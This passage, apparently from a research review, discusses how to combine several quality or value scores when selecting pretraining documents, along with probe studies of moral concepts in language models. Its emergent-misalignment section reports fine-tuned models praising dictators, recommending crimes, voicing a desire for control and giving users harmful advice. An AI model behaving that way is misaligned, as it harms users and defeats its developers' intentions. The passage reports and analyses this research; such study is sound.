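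Average sensitivity scores by subject, from medicine to entertainment, imply that at least 79% of the rated documents scored 5. A criterion on which nearly every text gets the top score can't correlate strongly with the others, even if the underlying qualities are closely related. A value rubric could easily have the same problem, because most web pages contain no obvious cruelty or deceit.

Peng and colleagues then trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens chosen by each criterion. Average accuracy on ten benchmarks ranged from 46.9% for professionalism to 48.7% for consistency of style. Training on documents with an overall score of 5 gave 49.1%, higher than any single criterion, and accuracy fell steadily with the overall score, to 38.4% for documents with a score of 1.

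This is some evidence for using a single number, at least for capability. But GPT-4 chose the overall score after reading the document and could give a criterion more weight in one text than in another, which an average of the 13 scores can't do.

The gains over random selection are less convincing. The model trained on documents chosen for sensitivity scored 48.3%, compared with 44.9% for random selection. Most documents get full marks for sensitivity, so filtering on it shouldn't help that much. Part of the gain may come from how the researchers balanced subjects when sampling. The accuracy figures for random selection and every other baseline are also identical to those in Wettig and colleagues' paper, so Peng and colleagues may have reused them instead of training new baseline models. In that case, differences in the corpus or the tests could also have contributed.

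### Learned weights for 25 scores

*Meta-rater* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gave each document 25 scores. Eleven came from small models trained as raters, including Wettig and colleagues' four ratings, the FineWeb educational score, and new ratings for professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness. Three more scores measured how closely a text's wording resembled books, Wikipedia or mathematical writing. The rest were simple statistics, such as the number of words.

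On a sample of 200,000 documents, the three resemblance scores had rank correlations above 0.95 with each other. The trained raters' scores had correlations below 0.6 with most other scores. Several of the simple statistics, including word and sentence counts, had correlations above 0.85 with each other, so an equal average of all 25 scores would count a text's length several times.

The researchers looked for better weights by trial and error:

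1. Draw 25 random weights, calculate the weighted sum for every document, and keep the documents with the highest sums.
2. Train a tiny proxy model, with 18 million parameters, on those documents, and measure its loss on other text. Loss is low when a model predicts text well.
3. Repeat with new random weights. The researchers settled on 256 proxy models, since doubling the number brought little further improvement.
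4. Fit a regression that predicts the loss from the weights.
5. Use the regression to estimate the loss for many more sets of weights, and average the best sets.

With 25 scores, equal weights would be 4% each. Educational value had the largest learned weight, 5.64%. Among the four new ratings, reasoning had 4.44%, professionalism 4.05% and cleanliness 1.17%. Writing style had 0.05%.

These weights do not reliably show which qualities matter most. When two scores correlate at 0.95, moving weight from one to the other barely changes which documents pass, so the regression has little basis for dividing the weight between them. A weight also depends on how widely a score varies, and the researchers report that the distributions differed greatly. In a document rubric that scored honesty and truthfulness separately, either score might likewise get a small weight simply because it overlaps with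 the other.

The weighted sum nevertheless selected better training data than any single score. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 43.8% with random documents, 46.2% with the best single score and 47.0% with the learned weights. An equal average of the 25 scores reached only 44.7%.

More surprisingly, the equal average of the four new ratings gave an accuracy of 44.1%, lower than the 45.3% to 45.9% that each gave alone. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this to the ratings' unequal distributions, which let some scores count for more than others. That can't be the whole explanation, because if one rating had dominated the average, the result should have been close to what that rating achieved alone. Perhaps the documents with the highest averages were too similar to each other. Chance may also have played a part, as the differences are small.

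The advantage over random selection persisted in larger models, at 1.7 points with 3.3 billion parameters and 3.1 points with 7.2 billion. The second figure may overstate the benefit because its baseline was unusually weak. The 7.2-billion-parameter model trained on random documents scored 52.1%, below the smaller model's 53.0%, despite having more parameters and more training data.

### Less weight for overlapping ratings

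If care and fairness scores mostly measure the same thing, an equally weighted average counts it twice. In *FIRE*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to correct for this kind of overlap among the four ratings from Wettig and colleagues.

They first put the ratings on a common scale. For each rating, they sorted the corpus, cut it into bands, and had GPT-4o judge whether documents from each band were more useful for pretraining than randomly chosen ones. Each band's new score was the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred its documents, and they used a smooth curve to fill in the values between bands. A document in the top tenth for writing style would thus score lower than one in the top tenth for educational value if GPT-4o found the stylish documents less useful.

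The combined score of a document is

γ₁o₁A₁ + γ₂o₂A₂ + γ₃o₃A₃ + γ₄o₄A₄

where A is the document's score on the common scale, γ is the win rate of the rating's top band (which the researchers call its reliability), and o is larger the less a rating overlaps with the others. To calculate o, they start with a table of how independent each pair of ratings is and add up each rating's row. They then repeat the sum 50 times, each time counting independence from another rating for more if that rating is itself independent. Google's PageRank algorithm ranks web pages in a similar way.

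Suppose care and fairness correlate at 0.8, all other pairs of the four values correlate at 0.3, and the independence of a pair is one minus its correlation. If the reliabilities are equal, care and fairness each get about 23% of the weight, and honesty and autonomy each get about 27%. Together, care and fairness still get 46%, so the correction is mild.

A rating that is mostly random error correlates weakly with every other rating, so this rule would reward it for low overlap. The reliability term offsets the problem, because the top band of a random rating would win only about half of its comparisons. That term would be harder to use for values. GPT-4o judged which document was better for pretraining, but a developer scoring values would have to ask which document is morally better, and the answer already depends on how much weight honesty should get relative to autonomy.

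Xu and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens and tested them on eight benchmarks. Random selection gave 47.5%, the best single rating 48.1% and the new combination 50.0%. An equal average of the four normalised ratings gave 47.1%, worse than random selection or any single rating. Zhuang and colleagues' average of four ratings also did worse than each of its parts, so this is unlikely to be a fluke of one experiment. Removing the overlap weights lowered the new combination's score by about two points, and removing the common scale lowered it by 3.3 points.

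The overlap between ratings also varied across the ranking. When the researchers recalculated the weights separately for documents of different quality, accuracy rose slightly, to 50.4%. A developer who keeps only the best documents should therefore check the correlations near the cut-off as well as across the whole corpus.

Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4o check samples of what each method had kept. Of the documents selected for writing style, 94% were well written by its judgment. For documents selected for required expertise, the share was 39%, and for the combined score it was 58%. So although writing style was one of the four ratings in the composite, about four in ten of the kept documents didn't have it. (Some of the other figures look wrong. Only 47% of documents selected for educational value counted as educational, compared with 97% of those selected for expertise.)

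The table compares the four studies. Accuracy figures are comparable within a row but not between rows, because the benchmarks and training runs differed.

| Study | Raters | Dimensions | Correlations | Average accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wettig and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo, comparing pairs on one criterion at a time | 4 | Mostly 0.45 to 0.55, lowest 0.29 | Random 44.9%, best single criterion 46.7%, mixture of selections 45.7% |
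| Peng and colleagues | GPT-4, scoring all criteria in one prompt | 14 | All positive, mostly below 0.8 | Random 44.9%, best single criterion 48.7%, top overall score 49.1% |
| Zhuang and colleagues | 11 small trained models, plus text statistics | 25 | Mostly below 0.6 for trained raters, above 0.95 for resemblance scores | Random 43.8%, best single score 46.2%, equal average 44.7%, learned weights 47.0% |
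| Xu and colleagues | The ratings from Wettig and colleagues | 4 | Combined score correlates strongly with all four | Random 47.5%, best single rating 48.1%, equal average 47.1%, weights for overlap 50.0% |

All four studies used the same corpus, SlimPajama, whose makers had already cleaned it and removed duplicates. The correlations would probably be higher on less filtered web text, which has more pages that score poorly on every quality.

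### Dimensions that correlate negatively

*Edu-QuRating*, which scored 322 million documents for education, used six dimensions, some of which were negatively correlated. Texts at a higher level of education scored lower for engagement and for suitability for primary schools. The lower score for primary schools is almost true by definition, since even a good university textbook is unsuitable for most eight-year-olds.

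If two standardised scores correlate at −0.5, their average has only a quarter of the variance of either score. A fine picture book and a fine physics textbook could both get middling averages. Neither end of the education scale is better than the other, so education level shouldn't be included in an average of merits. The same applies to any part of a value rubric that describes a text without judging it, such as its intended audience.

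Four principal components accounted for 95% of the variance in the six scores, but this figure alone doesn't establish that the scores have four dimensions. If all six scores correlated with each other at 0.85, four components would also account for 95%, and the first alone would account for 87.5%. The negative correlations between scores rule out that pattern. The six scores also can't be unrelated, because any four of six unrelated dimensions would account for only 67%.

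*propella-1*, which argues against single quality scores, describes each document by 18 properties. These include safety and integrity as well as quality, so they are closer to values than most of the criteria above. Later work has used the safety and integrity properties to compare whole corpora. Such comparisons don't show how the properties relate within a corpus. Two corpora could have the same average safety and quality even if the safest documents were the best written in one and the worst written in the other.

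### How much of the correlation is polish

A partial correlation estimates how strongly two scores would correlate among documents that were equal on a third. If writing style is taken as a measure of polish, the figures from Wettig and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much polish contributes to the correlations between other scores. Scores for facts, educational value and writing style all correlate with one another at about 0.5. Among documents with the same writing style, the correlation between facts and educational value would be about 0.33. The correlation between facts and required expertise would fall less, from about 0.5 to 0.43.

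By this estimate, polish explains less than half of the correlation. The estimate is probably somewhat low, because controlling for a noisy measure of style removes only part of polish's effect. The ratings for writing style also correlated at 0.50 with how predictable the text was to a language model, while those for required expertise were almost unrelated to it. Style ratings may therefore partly reflect how ordinary a text sounds.

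The scores from Peng and colleagues suggest a broader common factor. Across their 15 subject categories, average creativity and average professionalism correlate at −0.67. Coding texts, for example, averaged 2.0 for creativity and 4.5 for professionalism, while entertainment texts averaged 3.6 and 3.2. Yet the two criteria correlated positively across individual documents, so the more creative documents within a typical subject must also have tended to be the more professional ones. This pattern could come from real differences in quality, a halo effect, or garbled pages that score badly on nearly everything.

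A developer can test for this in value scores by adding a separate rating for polish. Suppose care and honesty correlate at 0.6, and each correlates with polish at 0.7. Among equally polished documents, care and honesty would correlate at only 0.22, so most of their apparent agreement would have come from polish. The agreement could still be real, because writers who work hard on their prose may also be more careful with facts.

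### Weights for prediction and weights for values

Zhuang and colleagues chose their weights to minimise loss on held-out text and then tested the result on knowledge, common sense and reading, so neither step involved values. A sample of the web contains scams and propaganda, and a model will predict these better if it was trained on similar texts. Minimising loss could therefore give even a perfectly accurate honesty score a weight of zero, or a negative weight if the method allowed it.

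Low loss isn't a reliable guide to capability. When Wettig and colleagues sampled training documents by their ratings for writing style, the resulting model had one of the lowest perplexities but gained almost nothing on the benchmarks. If weights tuned for low loss can miss what makes a model good at reading comprehension, there is little reason to expect them to identify what makes it honest.

The search procedure might still be useful with a different target. A developer could replace the loss with a measure of conduct, such as the scenarios in which Tice and colleagues had models choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. Proxy models with 18 million parameters are probably too small for such scenarios, so the developer would need larger ones and could train fewer of them. The developer would also have to decide how many scenarios should test honesty and how many should test respect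 for autonomy. If nine in ten tested honesty, the search would favour weights that produced honest models, even if those models respected autonomy somewhat less.

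## How language models represent different moral values

A small classifier, like the linear regression in the FineWeb recipe, can separate care from honesty only if the two values show up differently in the numbers that represent each text. If caring texts and honest texts differ from other texts in the same way, a regression for care and a regression for honesty will give nearly the same scores, however carefully the rubric distinguishes the values.

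How models represent values may also affect what they learn from the kept set. Suppose that scores are measured from the midpoint of 3, and that training on a document changes a model's conduct on each value by the document's score for that value plus a fraction s of its scores for the other three. The guide that recommends overruling the elderly mother scores 5 for kindness, fairness and honesty but 1 for respect for autonomy, so it changes the model's respect for autonomy by −2 + 6s. The model respects autonomy less if s is 0, but more if s is above a third. The more training on one value improves the others, the less a developer loses by averaging.

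### Linear probes and the angles between them

At each layer, a language model turns a text into a long list of numbers called activations, which define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the sum is above a threshold. The weights define a direction in the space, and the sum rises as the activations move in that direction.

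Researchers compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their directions. To calculate it, they scale each probe's weights so that the squares of the weights add up to 1, multiply the matching weights and add up the products. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within 0.1 of zero.

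The cosine between two probes equals the correlation between their scores when texts vary equally in every direction, but texts rarely do. Suppose two probes have a cosine of 0.26 because both respond to a shared component, which is high for any morally charged text. If the variance along that component is ten times the variance along the others, the two scores correlate at 0.78. A corpus that mixes sermons with parts lists could easily vary like this. So even when a low cosine makes it possible to score two values separately, the scores may still correlate strongly.

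### Six moral foundations in the OLMo models

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate probe for each of six moral foundations, the original five plus liberty. The main model was OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2, and two other Ai2 models served as checks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 40 pairs of sentences for each foundation, starting from handwritten examples. Each pair had a moral sentence and a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. Each probe learned from 32 pairs and distinguished moral from neutral sentences almost perfectly in the other eight.

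The average cosine between the six moral directions was 0.22 to 0.27, depending on the layer. Reblitz-Richardson built probes in the same way for six non-moral concepts, including tense, grammaticality and sentiment, and the average cosine between those directions was 0.013. The moral directions therefore overlap somewhat but are mostly distinct.

The probes for liberty and authority had a cosine of 0.32 at a middle layer, one of the highest in the set. Like the human labels for moral foundations, the probes detect whether a text involves a foundation, not whether it upholds it, so two foundations that often conflict can still have similar probes.

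Reblitz-Richardson also reports that the six directions have five "effective dimensions" at every layer, meaning that five principal components are needed to cover at least 90% of the variance among them. Five is the maximum because the analysis first subtracts the average of the six directions from each of them, so the remainders add up to zero and any five determine the sixth. Six random directions would also have five effective dimensions.

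The paper claims only that this result rules out a collapse into one direction. The result is weak support even for that, because subtracting the average removes what the directions share. If every pair had a cosine of 0.95, the participation ratio after subtraction would still be five. The low cosines are better evidence against collapse. Without the subtraction, six directions with a cosine of 0.26 between every pair have a participation ratio of 4.5 out of 6.

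The study has one author, covers one family of models, and uses synthetic sentences. The moral sentences were probably more emotional than the neutral ones, and Reblitz-Richardson did not test whether emotion explains what the directions share.

The test of whether the foundations fall into the two groups that moral foundations theory predicts could not have given a statistically significant result. There are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.10. The cosines also show almost no grouping, averaging 0.265 within the groups and 0.260 between them at the middle layer.

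### Dilemmas and ordinary posts

Reblitz-Richardson also tested 300 short dilemmas, 20 for each pair of foundations. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would prolong the patient's agony for hours. If the model represented a dilemma purely as a combination of two foundations, the dilemma's direction would lie in the plane defined by those foundations' directions. On average, that plane accounted for only 12% of the dilemma's direction, compared with 4% for planes of unrelated foundations.

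Some of the remaining 88% is probably narrative style, because the dilemmas were little stories and the original sentences were plain statements. The rest may represent the conflict between values. If so, separate classifiers for care and autonomy could miss part of what distinguishes a text where the two conflict, such as the guide about the elderly mother.

Probes trained on the plain statements still ranked more than 95% of the dilemmas above their neutral counterparts, but their cut-offs no longer suited the new text. As yes-or-no classifiers, the authority and loyalty probes did little better than chance. A developer who applies one cut-off to news, fiction and forum posts should check it on each type of text.

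*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* tests 14 models from four families on human-labelled Reddit posts. In the seven pretrained models, moral posts scored only 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations above the comparison texts. If the scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen moral post would outscore a randomly chosen comparison text only 69% of the time, even at the widest gap. Real posts are evidently much harder to separate than matched synthetic sentences.

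Post-training widened the gap for care in Llama-3.1-8B but narrowed the gaps for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. Two developers who follow the same recipe but start from different models could therefore end up with classifiers that differ in how well they separate the values.

### A single moral direction

Earlier work found a single moral direction. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) turned actions such as stealing, lying, loving and helping into questions such as "Should I lie?" They converted the questions into embeddings with BERT, an early language model from Google, and applied principal component analysis to the embeddings. The first component ran from things one shouldn't do to things one should, and its scores correlated well with people's judgments.

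That component accounted for 25.6% of the variance. With a different embedding model, the first two components accounted for 12.1% and 7.9%, and no single direction stood out.

This result is compatible with separate directions for the moral foundations. Schramowski and colleagues chose some very good actions, some very bad ones and some in between, so the largest difference in their sample was between good and bad. Suppose embeddings vary along six directions, one for good and bad and five for different kinds of moral concern, each with a variance of 1. The good–bad direction then accounts for 17% of the total variance. If choosing extreme actions raises that direction's variance to 4, its share rises to 44%. If the sample contains only different kinds of wrongs, such as theft, disobedience and desecration, the good–bad direction may account for almost none of the variance.

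The method used to find a direction also matters, and the table shows how much the average cosine varied within Reblitz-Richardson's study. The simpler method subtracts the average activations for neutral sentences from the average for moral ones, without training a probe.

| Concepts | Method | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Six non-moral concepts | Probes, matched neutral sentences for each concept | 0.013 |
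| Six moral foundations | Probes, matched neutral sentences for each foundation | 0.22 to 0.27 |
| Six moral foundations | Difference of averages, matched neutral sentences | About 0.41 |
| Six non-moral concepts | Probes, one set of neutral sentences for all | 0.53 |
| Six moral foundations, from published vignettes | Difference of averages, one set of neutral sentences for all | 0.42 to 0.62 |

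When every concept is compared with the same neutral sentences, the resulting directions share a component, because each one includes whatever is peculiar to those sentences. This component alone made unrelated concepts look more alike than the moral foundations had. *Tracing Moral Foundations* contrasts each foundation with either the other foundations or breaches of social convention, which tends to remove what the foundations share. The choice of comparison therefore affects how alike the foundations look.

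The directions also depend on the texts used to estimate them. When Reblitz-Richardson estimated each foundation's direction from the published vignettes and again from the synthetic sentences, the cosine similarity between the two versions was only 0.07 to 0.21. The estimates were noisy because there were only five vignettes per foundation, but a developer still shouldn't assume that a "care direction" found in one set of texts will work in another.

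### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specific set of examples, gives a different reason to suspect a single factor. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that models trained this way began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. They gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of this effect, which the researchers called emergent misalignment, disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

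In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated correct and incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, as insecure code does, while fine-tuning on correct answers never did. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. In mixed training sets, misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but for code, three quarters had to be wrong.

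Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause in the model's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. One feature responded to the speech of morally questionable characters and became more active in every misaligned model. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

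They suggest that a model learns many kinds of character during pretraining, and that then training it on bad advice in one field strengthens the malicious characters in all fields. If so, training a model to be dishonest about cars could also make it crueller and more manipulative, and these traits would share a strong common factor.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) supports a common factor. It compares changes in eight kinds of misbehaviour after fine-tuning on 13 datasets. In the pooled data, the first component accounts for 77.5% of the variance, and the effective number of dimensions is 1.63. The first component's share would be the same if every pair of behaviours correlated at 0.74. But the actual correlations differ between behaviours and datasets, and for insecure code two of them are slightly negative. Part of the common factor may reflect how easily models change, since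 a model strongly affected by fine-tuning will probably get worse in many ways at once.

Wang and colleagues also found several kinds of misalignment, which a single misalignment score would not have distinguished. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while strengthening a sarcasm feature produced factual errors. Models fine-tuned on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and those fine-tuned on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

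### Whether misaligned models share a direction

In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets end up with very similar misalignment directions, mostly with cosines above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, repeated the comparison with a wider range of data:

| Datasets behind the two misaligned models | Average cosine |
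|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |
| Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |

The directions were similar when both datasets looked like ordinary chat, and much less similar when one was code. Rewriting the same medical advice as code lowered the cosine similarity to 0.46. Some of the apparent common factor therefore comes from the format of the data, much as shared neutral sentences made unrelated concepts look alike.

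Li and colleagues also tried to remove misalignment from a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own misalignment direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised them to 15.3%. If both directions had represented the same general badness, removing either one should have reduced the misaligned answers.

The misalignment also spread unevenly. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned model's answers were less harmful when the question was further from the training data in the original model's activations, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. For document selection, this suggests that the carry-over s varies from question to question. For example, unkind texts about families might affect a model's advice to families more than its advice on tax.

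Nadaf's experiments are better evidence for a shared cause. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B process the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations between the two overlapped strongly across four unrelated fields, including code. Removing the shared part of these differences throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions had no effect.

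However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have blocked learning more generally. The shared part consisted of several directions. All the experiments used one model, which gave no more misaligned answers when trained on insecure code than when trained on the version presented as educational.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that even when two models have similar directions, different parts of their networks could be producing them.

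### Whether good values spread too

The harmful training texts in these studies tend to violate several values at once. Insecure code misleads its user and puts them in danger, and bad medical advice is both false and harmful. So a model getting worse in many ways after training on such texts doesn't show that a loss of honesty alone would make it less caring. It shows even less about whether more care would make it respect autonomy.

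Some evidence suggests that training a model to behave well in one area improves its behavior in others. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) started with a model trained to be helpful but not safe. Fine-tuning it on answers that followed a written constitution made it safer, even on categories of harm left out of the training examples. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) similarly reports that rewarding beneficial traits improves a model's conduct across domains. But avoiding harm in a new domain is different from gaining one value by training on another, such as respect for autonomy after training on kindness.

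Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to almost eliminate a misaligned model's misaligned answers, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. The model had behaved well before the harmful fine-tuning, so the examples may have restored its earlier behavior without teaching it anything new. Good pretraining data also seems to offer little protection against harmful fine-tuning. All four of Tice and colleagues' main models became misaligned after it, including the one pretrained on extra documents about well-behaved AI.

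Steering experiments, which push a model towards one value and measure the others, suggest that the other values do not all change equally. *Value Portrait* (2025) reports that steering GPT-4o towards power raised its score for achievement by 0.49 and lowered its score for universalism, which is opposite power on Schwartz's circle of values, by 1.10. The effect on other values also depends on the steering method. *Steering Geometry* (2026) reports that some methods preserve the relations between values that psychologists find in people, while others steer towards the target value equally well but shift related values unpredictably.

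A more direct test for document selection would train four copies of a model, each on texts that score high on one value and average on the other three, and then measure all four values in each copy. Suppose training on caring texts raised care by 10 points and honesty by 4, but lowered respect for autonomy by 3. Each point of care would then raise honesty by 0.4 points and lower respect for autonomy by 0.3. If fairness and honesty had no effect on autonomy, the guide about the elderly mother would lower respect for autonomy by 2.6 points instead of 2, because its kindness would lower it by another 0.6.

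## What selecting documents by their average score does

What a model learns from the kept set depends first on which documents are in it. The simplest selection rule applies a cut-off to a weighted mean, which multiplies each dimension's score by a weight and adds up the results:

composite = w₁ × care + w₂ × fairness + w₃ × honesty + w₄ × autonomy

The weights add up to 1, so an ordinary average of four values gives each a weight of 0.25. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, discuss such composites in league tables of countries and universities. They interpret the ratio of two weights as a rate of exchange, which is how far one score must rise to offset a one-point fall in another. With equal weights, a one-point rise in care offsets a one-point fall in autonomy. If autonomy has a weight of 0.4 and care a weight of 0.2, care must rise by two points to offset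 the same fall.

When one of four equally weighted scores falls by a point, the mean falls by a quarter of a point, wherever on the scale the fall occurs. A developer might hardly mind autonomy falling from 5 to 4 but object strongly to a fall from 2 to 1, where a text goes from pushy to coercive.

High scores can make up for a low one, and only the top of the scale limits how far. If four scores run up to 5 and average c, the lowest can't be below 4c − 15, because the other three can't exceed 5. A cut-off of 4 therefore allows a score of 1, while 4.25 allows nothing below 2 and 4.5 allows nothing below 3. Raising the cut-off to 4.5 would exclude both the guide that overrules the elderly mother and the dull but respectful leaflet that scores 4 on everything.

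### Nominal and effective weights

The nominal weights in the formula set how much a gain on one value offsets a loss on another, but a value's influence on which documents pass also depends on how widely its scores vary. When the scores are independent, each value contributes its squared weight times its variance to the variance of the composite score. If care scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 and autonomy scores 0.3, then under equal weights care contributes 16 times as much variance as autonomy (1.44/0.09).

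Psychometricians measure a dimension's influence on a composite score by its effective weight, which is the covariance of the dimension's weighted score with the composite, divided by the variance of the composite. In an average of just these two scores, care has a nominal weight of 50% but an effective weight of 94%.

If 99% of documents scored 4 for autonomy and 1% scored 1, the standard deviation would be about 0.3. Serious violations of a value may well be this rare. The value then has little effect on the overall ranking of the corpus, even if the developer scored it to catch the 1%. The sensitivity scores from Peng and colleagues have the same problem.

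The effective weights in published rankings often differ from the stated ones. In the 2008 university ranking of the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the teacher–student ratio had a weight of 20% and recruiters' opinions had a weight of 10%. Paruolo and colleagues calculated how well each indicator on its own predicted the final score. In a linear fit, recruiters' opinions accounted for 45% of the variance in that score and the teacher–student ratio for 19%.

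Standardising the scores before averaging removes the differences in spread, but it also changes how many points on one dimension make up for a point on another. One standard deviation of care now offsets one standard deviation of autonomy, so 1.2 points of care offset 0.3 points of autonomy. A document that scores one point lower on autonomy needs four more points of care to make up for it, which is the full width of a scale from 1 to 5. When the spreads differ, the developer cannot give the dimensions equal influence and also have a point on each count the same.

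Correlations between scores also affect how much each one influences the average, even when the scores are standardised. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who averages standardised scores for publications, teaching and administration. Teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, and publications correlate with neither. The average shares 66% of its variance with teaching but only 23% with publications. A researcher could fairly complain that publishing counts for about a third as much as teaching, although the formula gives them equal weight.

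A value rubric has the same problem if care and fairness correlate at 0.8 and every other pair at 0.3. With equal nominal weights, the effective weights are 28% each for care and fairness and 22% each for honesty and autonomy. The right correction depends on what "equal influence" means. If it means equal effective weights, the developer would give care and fairness about 23% each and the other two about 27% each. The overlap rule of Xu and colleagues gives the same weights in this example.

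*Purely analytic composites* (Beauducel and Kock, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which every dimension must correlate equally with the composite. To meet it, Beauducel and Kock multiply the desired weights by the inverse of the correlation matrix. In this example, that gives care and fairness weights of 18% each, and honesty and autonomy 32% each.

This method can produce absurd weights. If care correlates at 0.8 with each of the other three values, and those three correlate at 0.6 with one another, care gets a weight of −0.5 and the others get 0.5 each. All four then correlate equally with the composite, but lowering a document's care score raises its composite score if its other scores stay the same. For most of the six indices that Paruolo and colleagues studied, no set of non-negative weights could have given the indicators their stated importance.

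### Keeping the top tenth

The FineWeb developers kept less than a tenth of their corpus. To see how a cut of about that size affects four separate values, we can model them as standardised, normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.3 between every pair, and keep the 10% of documents with the highest mean score.

1. The mean of the four scores has a variance of (1 + 3 × 0.3)/4, or 0.475. Each dimension correlates with the mean at the square root of this, 0.69.
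2. The cut-off lies 1.28 standard deviations above the average of the composite. The kept documents lie 1.755 standard deviations above it on average.
3. Each dimension therefore rises by 0.69 × 1.755, or about 1.21 of its own standard deviations.

Selecting documents by their average score gives a good result for a single rule. Keeping the top tenth by care alone would raise care by 1.755 standard deviations but the other three values by only 0.53 each.

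The gain is an average, so individual documents in the kept set can still score low on a value. About 6% of kept documents score below the corpus average on any given dimension, and roughly a fifth do so on at least one. About 0.2% score more than one standard deviation below the average for autonomy, which would be about 60,000 documents in the set kept from a corpus of 322 million.

The table shows how the results depend on the correlation and the cut-off. The last column gives the share of documents selected by one value alone that are also selected by the mean, when both methods select the same number of documents.

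| Correlation in the corpus | Share kept | Rise in each dimension | Correlation in the kept set | Best documents for one value that the mean keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | 0.55 | 0.00 | 74% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 1.21 | −0.16 | 46% |
| 0.3 | 1% | 1.84 | −0.23 | 26% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 0.74 | 0.56 | 87% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 1.62 | 0.32 | 72% |
| 0.8 | 1% | 2.46 | 0.14 | 59% |

When a developer selects documents by their mean score, stricter cut-offs and weaker correlations between the values both increase the share of top documents for any single value that are lost. At a correlation of 0.3, a developer who keeps the top tenth by mean discards more than half of the documents in the top tenth for autonomy. A developer who keeps the top 1% by mean discards about three quarters of the top 1% for autonomy.

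A stricter cut-off reduces the share of kept documents that are below average on a given value, from 26% when half the corpus is kept to 6% when a tenth is kept and 0.7% when a hundredth is kept. Strict selection by the mean is therefore fairly good at avoiding poor documents but bad at finding documents that are outstanding in one respect.

These figures are based on normal distributions, but real scores on a five-point scale cluster at certain values and have long tails. If texts with rare, severe violations of one value were otherwise excellent, as the guide for the family is, the kept set would contain more of them than calculated.

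### Agreement that turns into opposition

Selecting by the mean also changes the correlations between the values. *Instrumental Variables with Treatment-Induced Selection* (2020) gives a general formula for normal variables, which the statistician G. M. Tallis published in 1965. For dimensions i and j, it amounts to

covariance in the kept set = sᵢⱼ − ψcᵢcⱼ/V

Here sᵢⱼ is the covariance of the two dimensions in the whole corpus, cᵢ and cⱼ are their covariances with the composite, and V is the variance of the composite. The term ψ is the share of the composite's variance that selection removes. It equals λ(λ − t), where t is the cut-off and λ is the average composite score of the kept documents, both in standard deviations above the corpus average. If selection keeps the top tenth of documents, ψ is 1.755 × (1.755 − 1.282), or 0.83.

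When every pair of dimensions correlates at 0.3, each dimension's covariance with the composite and the composite's variance are both 0.475. The formula then subtracts 0.83 × 0.475, or 0.395, from every variance and covariance. Each dimension's variance falls from 1 to 0.605, and the covariance between two dimensions falls from 0.3 to −0.095, which gives a correlation of about −0.16. A starting correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.32. With four equally correlated dimensions and a cut at the top tenth, any starting correlation below 0.55 turns negative.

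Most kept documents score only a little above the cut-off, so their averages are similar. If two documents have the same average and one scores higher on kindness, it must score lower on at least one other dimension.

*Searching for consistent associations with a multi-environment knockoff filter* (2021) uses the example of a school that admits applicants by a combined score for test results, grades and sports. Even if grades and sporting ability are unrelated among the applicants, they will be negatively correlated among those admitted, because a pupil with poor grades needed to be good at something else to get in. *Psychological networks in clinical populations* (2021) calls this distortion Berkson's bias when it comes from selecting patients by the sum of their symptoms.

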